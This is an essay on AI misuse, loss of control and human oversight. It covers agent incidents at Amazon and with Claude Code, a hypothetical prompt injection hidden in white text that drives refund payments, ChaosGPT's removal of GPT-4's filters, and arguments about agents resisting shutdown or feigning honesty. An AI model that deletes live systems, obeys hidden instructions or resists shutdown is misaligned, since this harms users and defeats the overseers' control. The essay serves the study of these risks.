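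Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", then told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial therefore addresses where in the company the incident happened, but not what role an AI tool played in it.

After the December outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder commented that these measures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem was simply user error. That is a little unfair, since peer review is also a sensible response to user error. But by requiring a second person to check such access, AWS accepted that it had relied too much on a single engineer and their tools.

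The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In its statements, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times also reported that the agent had an engineer's full permissions. Kiro was able to delete the environment because it had those permissions, and it did so because deletion was part of its plan. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand, but a person might not have chosen to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. It also sells such tools, so it has a reason to blame the settings. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check what they said.

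#### The dispute over the retail site

A similar argument followed in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping website. Responding to the Financial Times's coverage, Amazon said that AI-written code had caused none of the outages and that only one incident involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that its systems had let this error spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

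*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes contrary evidence from internal Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, which originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that this reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the outages. Amazon may have been correcting an error or protecting its reputation, and the deletion alone does not show which.

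If Amazon's account of the wiki incident is right, the tool had no operational authority. It gave advice and an engineer acted on it, so the incident was an honest mistake to which both contributed. The Kiro case is harder to classify because Kiro carried out the deletion itself.

### Which category fits Kiro

Nobody has suggested that the engineers wanted an outage, which rules out misuse. The outage also wasn't a loss of control in the severe sense that Bengio and colleagues use, because AWS restored the service within a day.

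Under the definitions of Shah and colleagues, whether Kiro made a mistake or was misaligned depends on what information it had. It may have had no information that customers were using the environment, in which case it made a mistake, like the agent that overloaded the power line. If it had that information and deleted the environment anyway, because its training favoured a quick, clean fix over keeping the service running, the outage would be a small case of misalignment. Kiro's logs might show which explanation is right, but Amazon has not published them.

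The incident could also be called an organisational failure. If AWS routinely gave agents their operators' permissions, replacing this engineer with a more careful one would have left the same risk with everyone else who used the tool. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a similar structural situation. Shah and colleagues would probably not call it structural, because they reserve the term for harms that a change to one system's safety controls would not have prevented. A compulsory second approval might well have prevented this one. On the public evidence, "organisational risk", a term from Hendrycks and colleagues, seems to fit best.

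| Explanation of the outage | Who is mainly to blame | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's error with access controls | The engineer, and whoever set up the access | Narrow the permissions, train staff, require a second reviewer |
| A mistake by an agent that lacked information | The team that let it act without that information | Tell the agent which systems are live, and hold deletions for approval |
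| Misalignment | The people who designed and trained the agent | Retrain the model, and monitor it as a possible threat |
| An organisational failure | The managers who let agents inherit engineers' permissions | Change the rule for every agent in the company |

Nearly all of this blame falls within Amazon, because it built Kiro, employed the engineer and set the rules. Which explanation is correct matters more to Kiro's other users. If the fault lay only in AWS's access controls, they need to check their own settings, but if Kiro tends to choose drastic repairs, they have the same problem that AWS had.

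Nolan describes a similar accident in which one person held almost every role. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when a set-up mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. It erased the live site and a database holding years of course data, which Grigorev recovered with help from AWS support. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes. Because he had chosen the tool, set its limits and owned the data, there was little room for dispute about who was responsible.

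### Agents that outsiders hijack

The definition of loss of control refers to people "with authority over the tool" because the person directing a tool sometimes has none. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a website or a database, and the agent may follow them against its user's wishes. Bengio and colleagues call such attacks particularly difficult to defend against because the instructions arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

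Suppose a fraudster sends the telephone company a complaint as a document and adds, in white text on the white page, an instruction for any system reading it to refund $50 to each of 200 accounts. A clerk would see an ordinary complaint, but the agent receives all the text. If it treats the hidden line as an instruction to follow, it makes the payments with the company's own credentials. It needs no approval, because the company lets it issue refunds of up to $50 on its own.

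The fraudster has misused the agent, and the company has lost control of it for as long as the payments continue. Both descriptions are correct because they concern different people. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, the agent may also have made a mistake if it could not tell that the line came from a stranger. Bengio and colleagues discuss hijacking briefly in their chapter on malfunctions and return to it under cyberattacks.

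The second description is more useful to the company, which can limit the total that the agent pays out in a day or require a person's approval when many refunds follow from a single document. The company will probably never catch the fraudster, and screening its own staff would not have helped, because none of them did anything wrong.

### People who remove an AI's restraints

A person may also give up control of an AI on purpose. About a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project bypassed its safety filters and turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". According to Hendrycks and colleagues, ChaosGPT collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets to win people over, but it could not plan well enough to do any damage.

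If a much more capable agent received the same instructions, the event would begin as misuse and could turn into loss of control. At the start, the person who launches the agent intends the harm and can still switch it off. Once the agent has copied itself to computers that this person cannot reach, nobody can stop it, so it makes no practical difference if the person comes to regret launching it.

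Hendrycks and colleagues list this danger under malicious use, while Bengio and colleagues discuss it as a route to loss of control. Both mention motives other than malice. Some people believe that AI should succeed humanity, and others may become attached to a chatbot and want to free it for its own sake. Freeing an AI out of affection is not "misuse" in the strict sense, because the person intends no harm, but the result could be just as bad.

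Most people who remove a restraint at work do so for ordinary reasons. The Uber engineers turned off the brake to make the car look better. Nolan reports that some programmers let coding agents act without asking for permission, partly because it saves time.

### Obedient AI and the seizure of power

An AI that works perfectly and does whatever its commanders want could still help them take over the country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this possibility. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do those people's work and obeyed a few leaders would remove that obstacle.

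Hendrycks and colleagues had made a similar point about surveillance, which once required a government to enlist huge numbers of willing officials. They call misuse by governments "top-down" and misuse by citizens "bottom-up", and note that preventing one can encourage the other. A government that fears terrorists might keep powerful AI in the hands of a trusted minority, which could then entrench itself.

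By the definition at the start of this section, the takeover is only misuse, because the people with authority over the AI intend what it does and can stop it at any time. But everybody else has lost control of their government. Chin and colleagues' definition fits this case better because it makes control depend on whose goals are in question. The leaders can reliably achieve their goals, but the citizens no longer can. "Loss of human control" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which humans have lost it.

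The case also exposes a gap in Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse, which requires the user to act against the developer's intent. If the leaders of an AI company used their own model to seize power, the user and the developer would have the same intent. The definition suits a company that sells access to strangers better than an organisation that uses tools it built itself. Critch and Russell's questions cover the case more easily because they directly concern whether the creators intend harm and whether they act for a state.

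Better alignment would not solve the problem of misuse and might make it worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the extreme form "catastrophic aligned AGI misuse", in which a group uses AGI to dominate the world. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Preventing such misuse once is not enough, since the people, the technology or the institutions may change later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think alignment could in principle reduce the risk of misalignment without this effect, and also recommend good governance and methods of controlling AI systems.

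An ordinary organisation faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If the finance director can instruct every agent in the payments department, and those agents have replaced the staff who used to query odd transfers, fraud becomes easier because the agents follow his or her instructions.

### Who answers for what the tool does

When a person misuses a tool, it is usually clear whom to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there may be nobody to blame. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could know and control what it would do. If the machine keeps learning from experience, its maker can no longer predict its behaviour, even in principle, and its operator may not be able to either. It seems unfair to blame them for an act they could not foresee, and blaming the machine is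 pointless.

One reply is that whoever grants the permissions is responsible for the result. A manager who lets an agent delete live systems may be unable to predict which one it will delete, or when, but can foresee that it may delete the wrong one and can withhold the permission. We judge employers in much the same way when they give a new recruit the keys to the safe. The senior AWS employee who called the outages "entirely foreseeable" seems to have meant this kind of foresight.

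This reply works well for most self-built tools, because the organisation decides what the agent can reach. It works less well when whoever grants a permission does not understand how much it covers. Amazon said its engineer had broader permissions than expected, so someone had granted access without realising it. The organisation can still be responsible for not keeping track, although blaming only the engineer who was using the tool would be harsh.

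Hendrycks and colleagues would place more of the burden on developers. They propose that companies be legally liable for the actions of their general-purpose AIs, perhaps under strict liability, which applies even to a company that took reasonable care. The developer often has more control over the system than its customers do, and a company that has to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. When a company trains its own model and uses it internally, both proposals place the burden on the same organisation. They differ when a firm builds an agent around a model it bought, because the firm chose the permissions and the vendor shaped the behaviour. Strict liability would ensure that someone compensates the victims, but it would not answer Matthias's question about moral blame.

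Neither proposal works well for harm that arises between organisations. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the American stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell use the crash as their example of diffusion of responsibility. No firm had authorised anything beyond its own algorithm's trading. Bengio and colleagues expect similar trouble with groups of AI agents, because it may be hard to establish when and how a failure occurred, and they treat liability for agents as an unsolved problem for policymakers.

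### Where the distinction helps and where it misleads

The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters most when choosing defences. Against misuse, a developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests, restricts dangerous capabilities to vetted users and watches for suspicious use. Against misalignment, Shah and colleagues suggest treating the AI itself as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring, even if every user is honest. An organisation that checks only its staff or only its agent is unprotected against harm from the other.

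Distinguishing misuse from loss of control also prevents a common misunderstanding. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has found that newcomers tend to assume that an AI catastrophe must involve someone who wants it, and that they keep assuming this after many corrections. He was replying to *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023). Krueger, also an AI researcher, wanted people to stop dividing AI risks into those two categories without further explanation. He argued that "accident" suggests something nobody could have predicted and "misuse" suggests a villain, while he expected most of the danger to come from people who see a risk and accept it because they stand to gain. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, disagreed about the connotations. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing,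 whereas "structural" can sound as if nobody did anything wrong.

Krueger's point about recklessness applies to tools that organisations build for themselves. An investigator who asks only whether somebody meant harm or the machine went wrong could miss the decision to switch off the Uber car's brake, or to let an agent work with an engineer's full permissions. These decisions are easier to change than a criminal's motives or a model's training. A daily limit on the refund agent's payments would reduce the losses from the dishonest clerk, the hidden instruction and the misread invoice. It would not help with an industry that has dismissed its complaints staff, or with a director who can raise the limit.

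## How writers have described the danger since 1960

In December 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, told a scientific meeting in Chicago that a machine can produce things its makers did not put into it. By the 1950s many people believed it could not, and so dismissed the novelist Samuel Butler's nineteenth-century prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Later writers have disagreed with Wiener, and with each other, about what would cause people to lose control of their own tools.

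### Machines that outrun their operators

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine may finish its task long before anyone works out what it was doing, which makes criticism too late, even though people can probably understand any machine they build if they have enough time. He compared this to a driver whose brakes work but who reacts too slowly to avoid hitting a wall.

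Wiener thought that a lack of information could be as dangerous as the lack of an off switch. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but send back no signal about the position of his body, so he cannot stand up. His business example was a bottle factory run for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsellable bottles, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

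A badly stated purpose does more damage when nobody has time to correct it. Wiener recalled a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes on a magic monkey's paw for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He also imagined a military computer that learns from war games and wins on points in a way that destroys its own country, because the rules for victory differ from the country's aims. He concluded that if people cannot interrupt a machine, they must be sure that its purpose is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

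Norbert Wiener's evidence that machines could surpass their makers came from an IBM checkers program. It used past games to adjust the weight it gave to each feature of a position, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. That programmer, Arthur Samuel, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960.

Samuel answered that a machine is not a genie and has no will, according to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains will not take over the world. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) added that people ought to delegate some problems to machines. He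 held the same view two decades later. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears largely unjustified, although he admitted that computers had outgrown the limits Wiener once expected.

Wiener's argument did not depend on machines having a will, though Samuel was right that they do not need one. Knight Capital's router had no will and still did great damage by running old code. That was a human failing, as Samuel would probably have said. But his claim that the programmer writes the rules is less true now, because training, not a programmer, produces the rules by which a language model chooses its next step. Even Samuel's own program adjusted its weights based on games.

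Wiener's point about time has held up better, and it applies to the telephone company's refund agent, which had a working stop button that did not help. But Wiener largely treated the machine's speed as fixed, and an organisation can often slow a machine down. For example, a cap on hourly refunds gives people time to notice an error even if they stated the agent's purpose badly.

### One powerful system with the wrong goal

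Wiener's examples were mostly fast machines with narrow tasks. The statistician I. J. Good imagined a much more capable one. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote this prediction often leave out the condition. They also tend to omit the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

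In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) explained why the machine might not be docile. He argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A highly intelligent machine might have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. A system can usually do more for its goal if it is still running next year than if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would then stop working towards the present one. These aims are subsidiary intentions of the kind Samuel described, but they can arise without any programmer foreseeing them.

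Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treated catastrophe as the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine. He argued that even a system built only to calculate digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove anyone who might interfere.

#### The off switch

In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quoted this in slides for a 2017 workshop and explained why it might fail. A robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its off switch because "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (Russell, 2017). He attributed the problem to the usual way of building AI, which is to give a machine an objective that it pursues as well as it can. In a later essay, Russell argued that this approach becomes untenable in the real world because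 people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly.

His remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose the telephone company's agent is about to send a batch of refunds. It estimates a 60% chance that the batch will benefit the company by $10,000 and a 40% chance that it will cost the company the same amount. If the agent sends the batch without checking, the expected gain is $2,000. If it first gives a supervisor who knows whether the batch is good the chance to stop it, the expected gain is $6,000, because a bad batch never goes out. An agent whose goal is to benefit the company therefore does better by not disabling its off switch.

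The agent has this incentive only if it is unsure and the supervisor judges well enough. An agent that is certain the batch is good gains nothing by waiting. If the supervisor makes the right decision only 60% of the time, the expected gain falls back to $2,000, and with a worse supervisor the agent would do better to ignore the switch. Wiener's problem also remains, since the switch is useless if the supervisor decides too slowly.

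#### Whether useful power is power an agent will seek

Critics have mostly disputed the inference from what would help an agent to what it will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, agrees that power is useful for many goals but argues that this is not enough to predict catastrophe. One must show that many AI agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He notes that money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

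Thorstad also tested an example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in which people ask an AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a modern system need not take instructions as literally as Wiener's monkey's paw. It is weaker evidence of how a system would act, because a model can state a rule correctly in conversation and still break it during a long task.

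In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine the argument. He imagined a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asked which choices would be rational for it. He found that the agent would lean towards choices that preserve its present desires, leave less to chance and give it more options later, but found no general lean towards survival or acquiring resources. For example, if the agent's only goal is to bring someone milk from the shop as soon as possible, a detour to gather resources would delay it.

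*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies with an argument that does not depend on random desires. If a goal requires an agent to keep running for some time, switching the agent off early makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. The paper concedes that this argument shows only that an incentive exists, not how strong it is, and so is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

An agent may also have reasons to accept being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a dog that likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. Perhaps an agent could likewise prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. Thorstad contrasts this with a theorem by Elliott Thornley, who proved that under six conditions an agent that prefers the results of staying on will try to prevent its shutdown. One condition is that the agent cares only about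 the results and not about whether it has interfered with its shutdown button. A developer could try to build an agent that also cares about whether it has interfered.

Many goals give an AI system an incentive to avoid being shut down, but other goals or good training might outweigh it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes power-seeking as a default tendency and lists the other claims needed to argue that it would lead to catastrophe. One is that developers cannot reliably remove the tendency before they deploy a system. Philosophers cannot settle that claim by argument alone, because it is largely about training methods.

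### Control that leaks away through institutions

In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a failure in two parts. In the first, society gets better at pursuing whatever it can measure, and its other aims lose out. The failure he described is slower than a sudden takeover by one malicious system, which he thought was probably the wrong picture.

Christiano gave the example of a police force, which can count reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime. If it uses machine learning to lower the count, the easiest methods may eventually include hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. For a while, people notice such tricks and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complicated, this becomes too hard for unaided people, so they automate it and judge the new system by another measure. Christiano expected that there might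 be no clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, and that countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

In the second part, Christiano argued that training can favour systems that seek influence, because developers keep the systems that perform well and such a system will perform well to gain more influence. Tests may not remove it, because if developers promote whichever systems seem honest, its best strategy is to seem honest. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He feared that they would behave usefully until people depended on them too heavily to recover from a widespread failure, and then stop cooperating.

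Such a failure could happen without any visible disaster. As armies and government offices become more automated, leaders may keep their titles and formal powers but find that their orders have no effect. If they try to restore control, they have to rely on the same automated institutions. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people could eventually be unable to undo such changes, because nearly all the "people" doing anything in the world would by then be AI systems that did not want to undo them.

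One objection is that this already describes much of modern life. Companies chase quarterly figures and lobby against the public interest without AI, and Christiano accepted that the early stages would look similar. In his view, AI makes trial and error much more powerful relative to human reasoning. A more hopeful reply is that people could also use AI to improve their own reasoning and to inspect other systems. That would work only if they could tell good advice from advice that merely seems good, which is the same measurement problem.

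#### Critch's automated companies

Christiano's story covers society as a whole. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *TASRA*, described how individual firms could lose control to tools they had chosen to use. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find they can let it direct their staff. They could still take the work back at this stage, but each has a reason not to, because firms that automate less begin to fall behind.

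The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives. Highly automated companies make deals faster than others, and those in construction, materials, property and utilities increasingly trade among themselves. Together with robotic factories, they form what Critch calls a production web, which can operate without outside companies. One of these companies then builds an assistant that does software engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace most of the companies' human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

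By now nobody can say exactly what the companies are trying to achieve. Each one roughly maximises production in its industry, but its real objectives are encoded in a large network of numbers that developers tuned when the management software was new. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to their own digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members cannot tell whether their companies still serve people or merely keep them content. The courts offer little help because they judge competition cases by harm to consumers, and the goods are plentiful and cheap.

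Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can halt production. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen until people can no longer survive.

Critch varied the details of his story to show that they matter little. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. When people ask their governments to shut the companies down, the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war.

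The cause in every version is competitive pressure to produce. Critch compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that friend soon rejoins them. It does not matter who walks in front. Likewise, if one company refused to automate, another would take its place. Critch therefore recommends reducing the pressure as well as making each AI system safer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of structural risk is similar, but Critch pays more attention to the feedback that keeps the process going.

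Other researchers objected that Critch's companies just have badly aligned software. They argued that a program that served its shareholders would warn the board and help it negotiate with other firms. Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. A board might meet its automated chief executive regularly, decide the meetings make the company too slow, and tell the program to act without them. The program obeys, and its decisions drift a little further from what the board wants. Each board wants all the others to slow down, but none wants to do so first.

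The early part of the story is believable because the boards give up their authority for ordinary business reasons and no machine deceives them. The later part needs stronger assumptions. Companies that sell to people must still satisfy them to some extent, so the companies in the web have to trade mainly with each other before human customers lose their influence. Governments must also miss every chance to act. Some of the first steps resemble what firms do now, especially in the version that starts with engineers, since many organisations already build software with coding agents instead of buying it. But companies in every economy still need human customers.

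### How "loss of control" entered official policy

These essays used "losing control" as an ordinary expression. After 2023 it became an official category of risk. The South Korean internet company NAVER used it in a 2024 safety policy, and governments followed in 2025 with the EU Code and the Senate bill. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53, also from 2025, includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must identify, respond to and report.

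Companies look for loss of control in different ways. Chin and colleagues found that xAI treats loss of control and malicious use as its two main categories of risk, and measures tendencies such as deception and flattery. Google DeepMind considers whether a model could undermine human control. Meta wants to be able to understand and oversee its systems, so it watches for abilities such as recognising when they are being tested. NAVER reviews its models' capabilities whenever their performance improves substantially.

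These checks mostly examine the model, which suits the danger that Bostrom and Russell described. They would reveal much less about a company like those in Critch's story, where the model may pass every test while the board keeps cancelling meetings with it.

Stix and colleagues complain that "loss of control" has no agreed meaning. Some writers reserve it for AI more intelligent than people, while others apply it to any sufficiently capable AI. Some definitions concern control and others concern oversight, and an organisation can lose one without the other. Other industries have long used the phrase for different events, such as a car skidding off its path or a thief obtaining personal data. Stix and colleagues fear that false alarms over minor faults will lead people to dismiss the serious danger as speculation.

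Chin and colleagues propose a definition that widens the meaning of "loss of control", while Stix and colleagues propose a threshold that narrows it. A government that asked companies to report every loss of control would therefore receive very different numbers of reports depending on which it adopted.

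## How people inside an organisation stop overseeing a tool they can still switch off

The boards in Critch's story stopped meeting their automated chief executives because the meetings slowed business down. Industrial plants had a milder form of this problem decades earlier, when operators who had run a process by hand began watching a computer run it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that such automation leaves the hardest interventions to people but takes away the practice they need to make them.

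### What automation leaves for people to do

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the ones they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails. Operators usually take over when something is wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than normal running, yet they may not have touched the controls for months. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output with a few smooth actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots and then cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.

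Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. Someone who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds knows much less about the plant's current state.

Watching is also difficult. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this because, as Bainbridge wrote, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". And if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look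 acceptable.

She expected some of this to get worse with time, because the first people to supervise automated plants had learned the work by doing it and their successors would not have. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

Her plants ran physical processes, where a few minutes' delay can matter a lot. An office that uses an AI agent often has more time, since staff can read a change afterwards and sometimes reverse it. But its reviewers have a less predictable job, because they have no equivalent of a plant's target temperatures and pressures for judging whether a correction to billing code is good.

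In an invented example, a telephone company has 30 clerks who each handle 50 refund claims a day. It builds an agent to propose refunds and has the clerks approve each one. The agent is nearly always right, so the clerks begin to approve its proposals at a glance. Managers see the queue moving faster and send the agent more kinds of claim. The clerks can no longer read every proposal, so the company lets small refunds through without review. It does not replace clerks who leave, and after two years only three remain. They have not worked out a refund by hand since the agent arrived. Meanwhile, the fraud team and the finance department have connected their own software to the agent's records. The company can still switch the agent off, but it can no longer handle its claims without the agent.

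Nobody at the company decided to stop overseeing the agent. Each change saved time or money, and for most of the two years the company could have reversed it cheaply.

### How approval becomes a habit

The best data on routine approval come from programmers, whose coding agents ask permission before running commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. To test for it, the company had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

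Anthropic sells the agent and used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. The testers were also working in a test environment on somebody else's project, so they had little to lose, and engineers protecting their own systems would probably do better. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habit, but it may be partly because testers who clicked through quickly would have reached 50 requests sooner. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, perhaps because plans are fewer and easier to understand than commands.

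Programmers' own accounts support this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked about seven types of action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands, and 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

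Respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types. The sample was not representative, and people may misremember what they approve.

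People stop overseeing a tool partly because its requests for approval are numerous and hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems that agents caused with users' files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research on permission requests that showing people a request does not ensure that they understand it.

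Fewer approvals need not mean less oversight, however. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let about 20% of sessions run with every action approved automatically, and experienced users do so more often. But Wu and colleagues point out that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Someone who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may have more control than someone who routinely approves every action. That depends on the person actually watching, which 57% said they did in the survey. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents had done.

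#### An experiment on correcting an AI's suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in 2,784 people, who read tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had picked out the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the "AI" suggestions themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. Each person saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with wrong suggestions.

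Some participants, chosen at random, had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others and accepted more wrong ones. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it makes the result look better than it is for a company where a missed fault does more harm than a false alarm.

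Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did showing people three wrong suggestions at the start. Attitudes to AI mattered more, with sceptical participants catching more errors than those who liked it. The type of error mattered most. People caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Many of them were probably trying hard but did not know enough, in which case telling reviewers to concentrate would achieve little.

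Beck and colleagues recruited crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments. Professionals may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Studies in which experts did realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of it, or none. But expertise does not fully protect people, since the programmers who approve commands without reading them are also doing their own jobs.

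### When the agent outgrows its reviewers

Even an attentive reviewer can read only so much. In another invented example, an agent makes 2,000 changes a day to a company's software, and 4 of them are harmful. One reviewer can check 160 changes in an eight-hour day, or one every three minutes, and spots 80% of the faults in the changes that he or she reads. If the company picks those changes at random, the number of harmful changes that get through on an average day is

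4 × (1 − share of changes checked × share of seen faults spotted).

The reviewer checks 8% of the changes, so about 3.7 of the 4 harmful ones get through.

| Arrangement | Changes checked | Seen faults spotted | Harmful changes that get through each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8% | 80% | 3.7 |
| Ten reviewers | 80% | 80% | 1.4 |
| Ten reviewers, less accurate through habit | 80% | 50% | 2.4 |
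| Ten reviewers who do no better than Anthropic's testers | 80% | 13.6% | 3.6 |

Hiring nine more people removes well over half of the harm, but habit can undo much of that gain. In the last row, ten inattentive reviewers stop barely more harmful changes than one attentive reviewer does. Attention could plausibly decline this much because harmful changes are rare. Each reviewer sees one about every three days and otherwise reads only harmless ones, much like the operators who watched displays where nothing happened.

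The company could limit the agent to 160 changes a day, the number that one reviewer can read. At the same fault rate, a harmful change would then get through about once every 16 days, but the company would lose 92% of the agent's output, and it presumably built the agent for that output. The company is more likely to give the agent more work. If it doubles the agent's work and keeps one reviewer, 7.7 harmful changes will get through each day. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of programmers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code that agents write.

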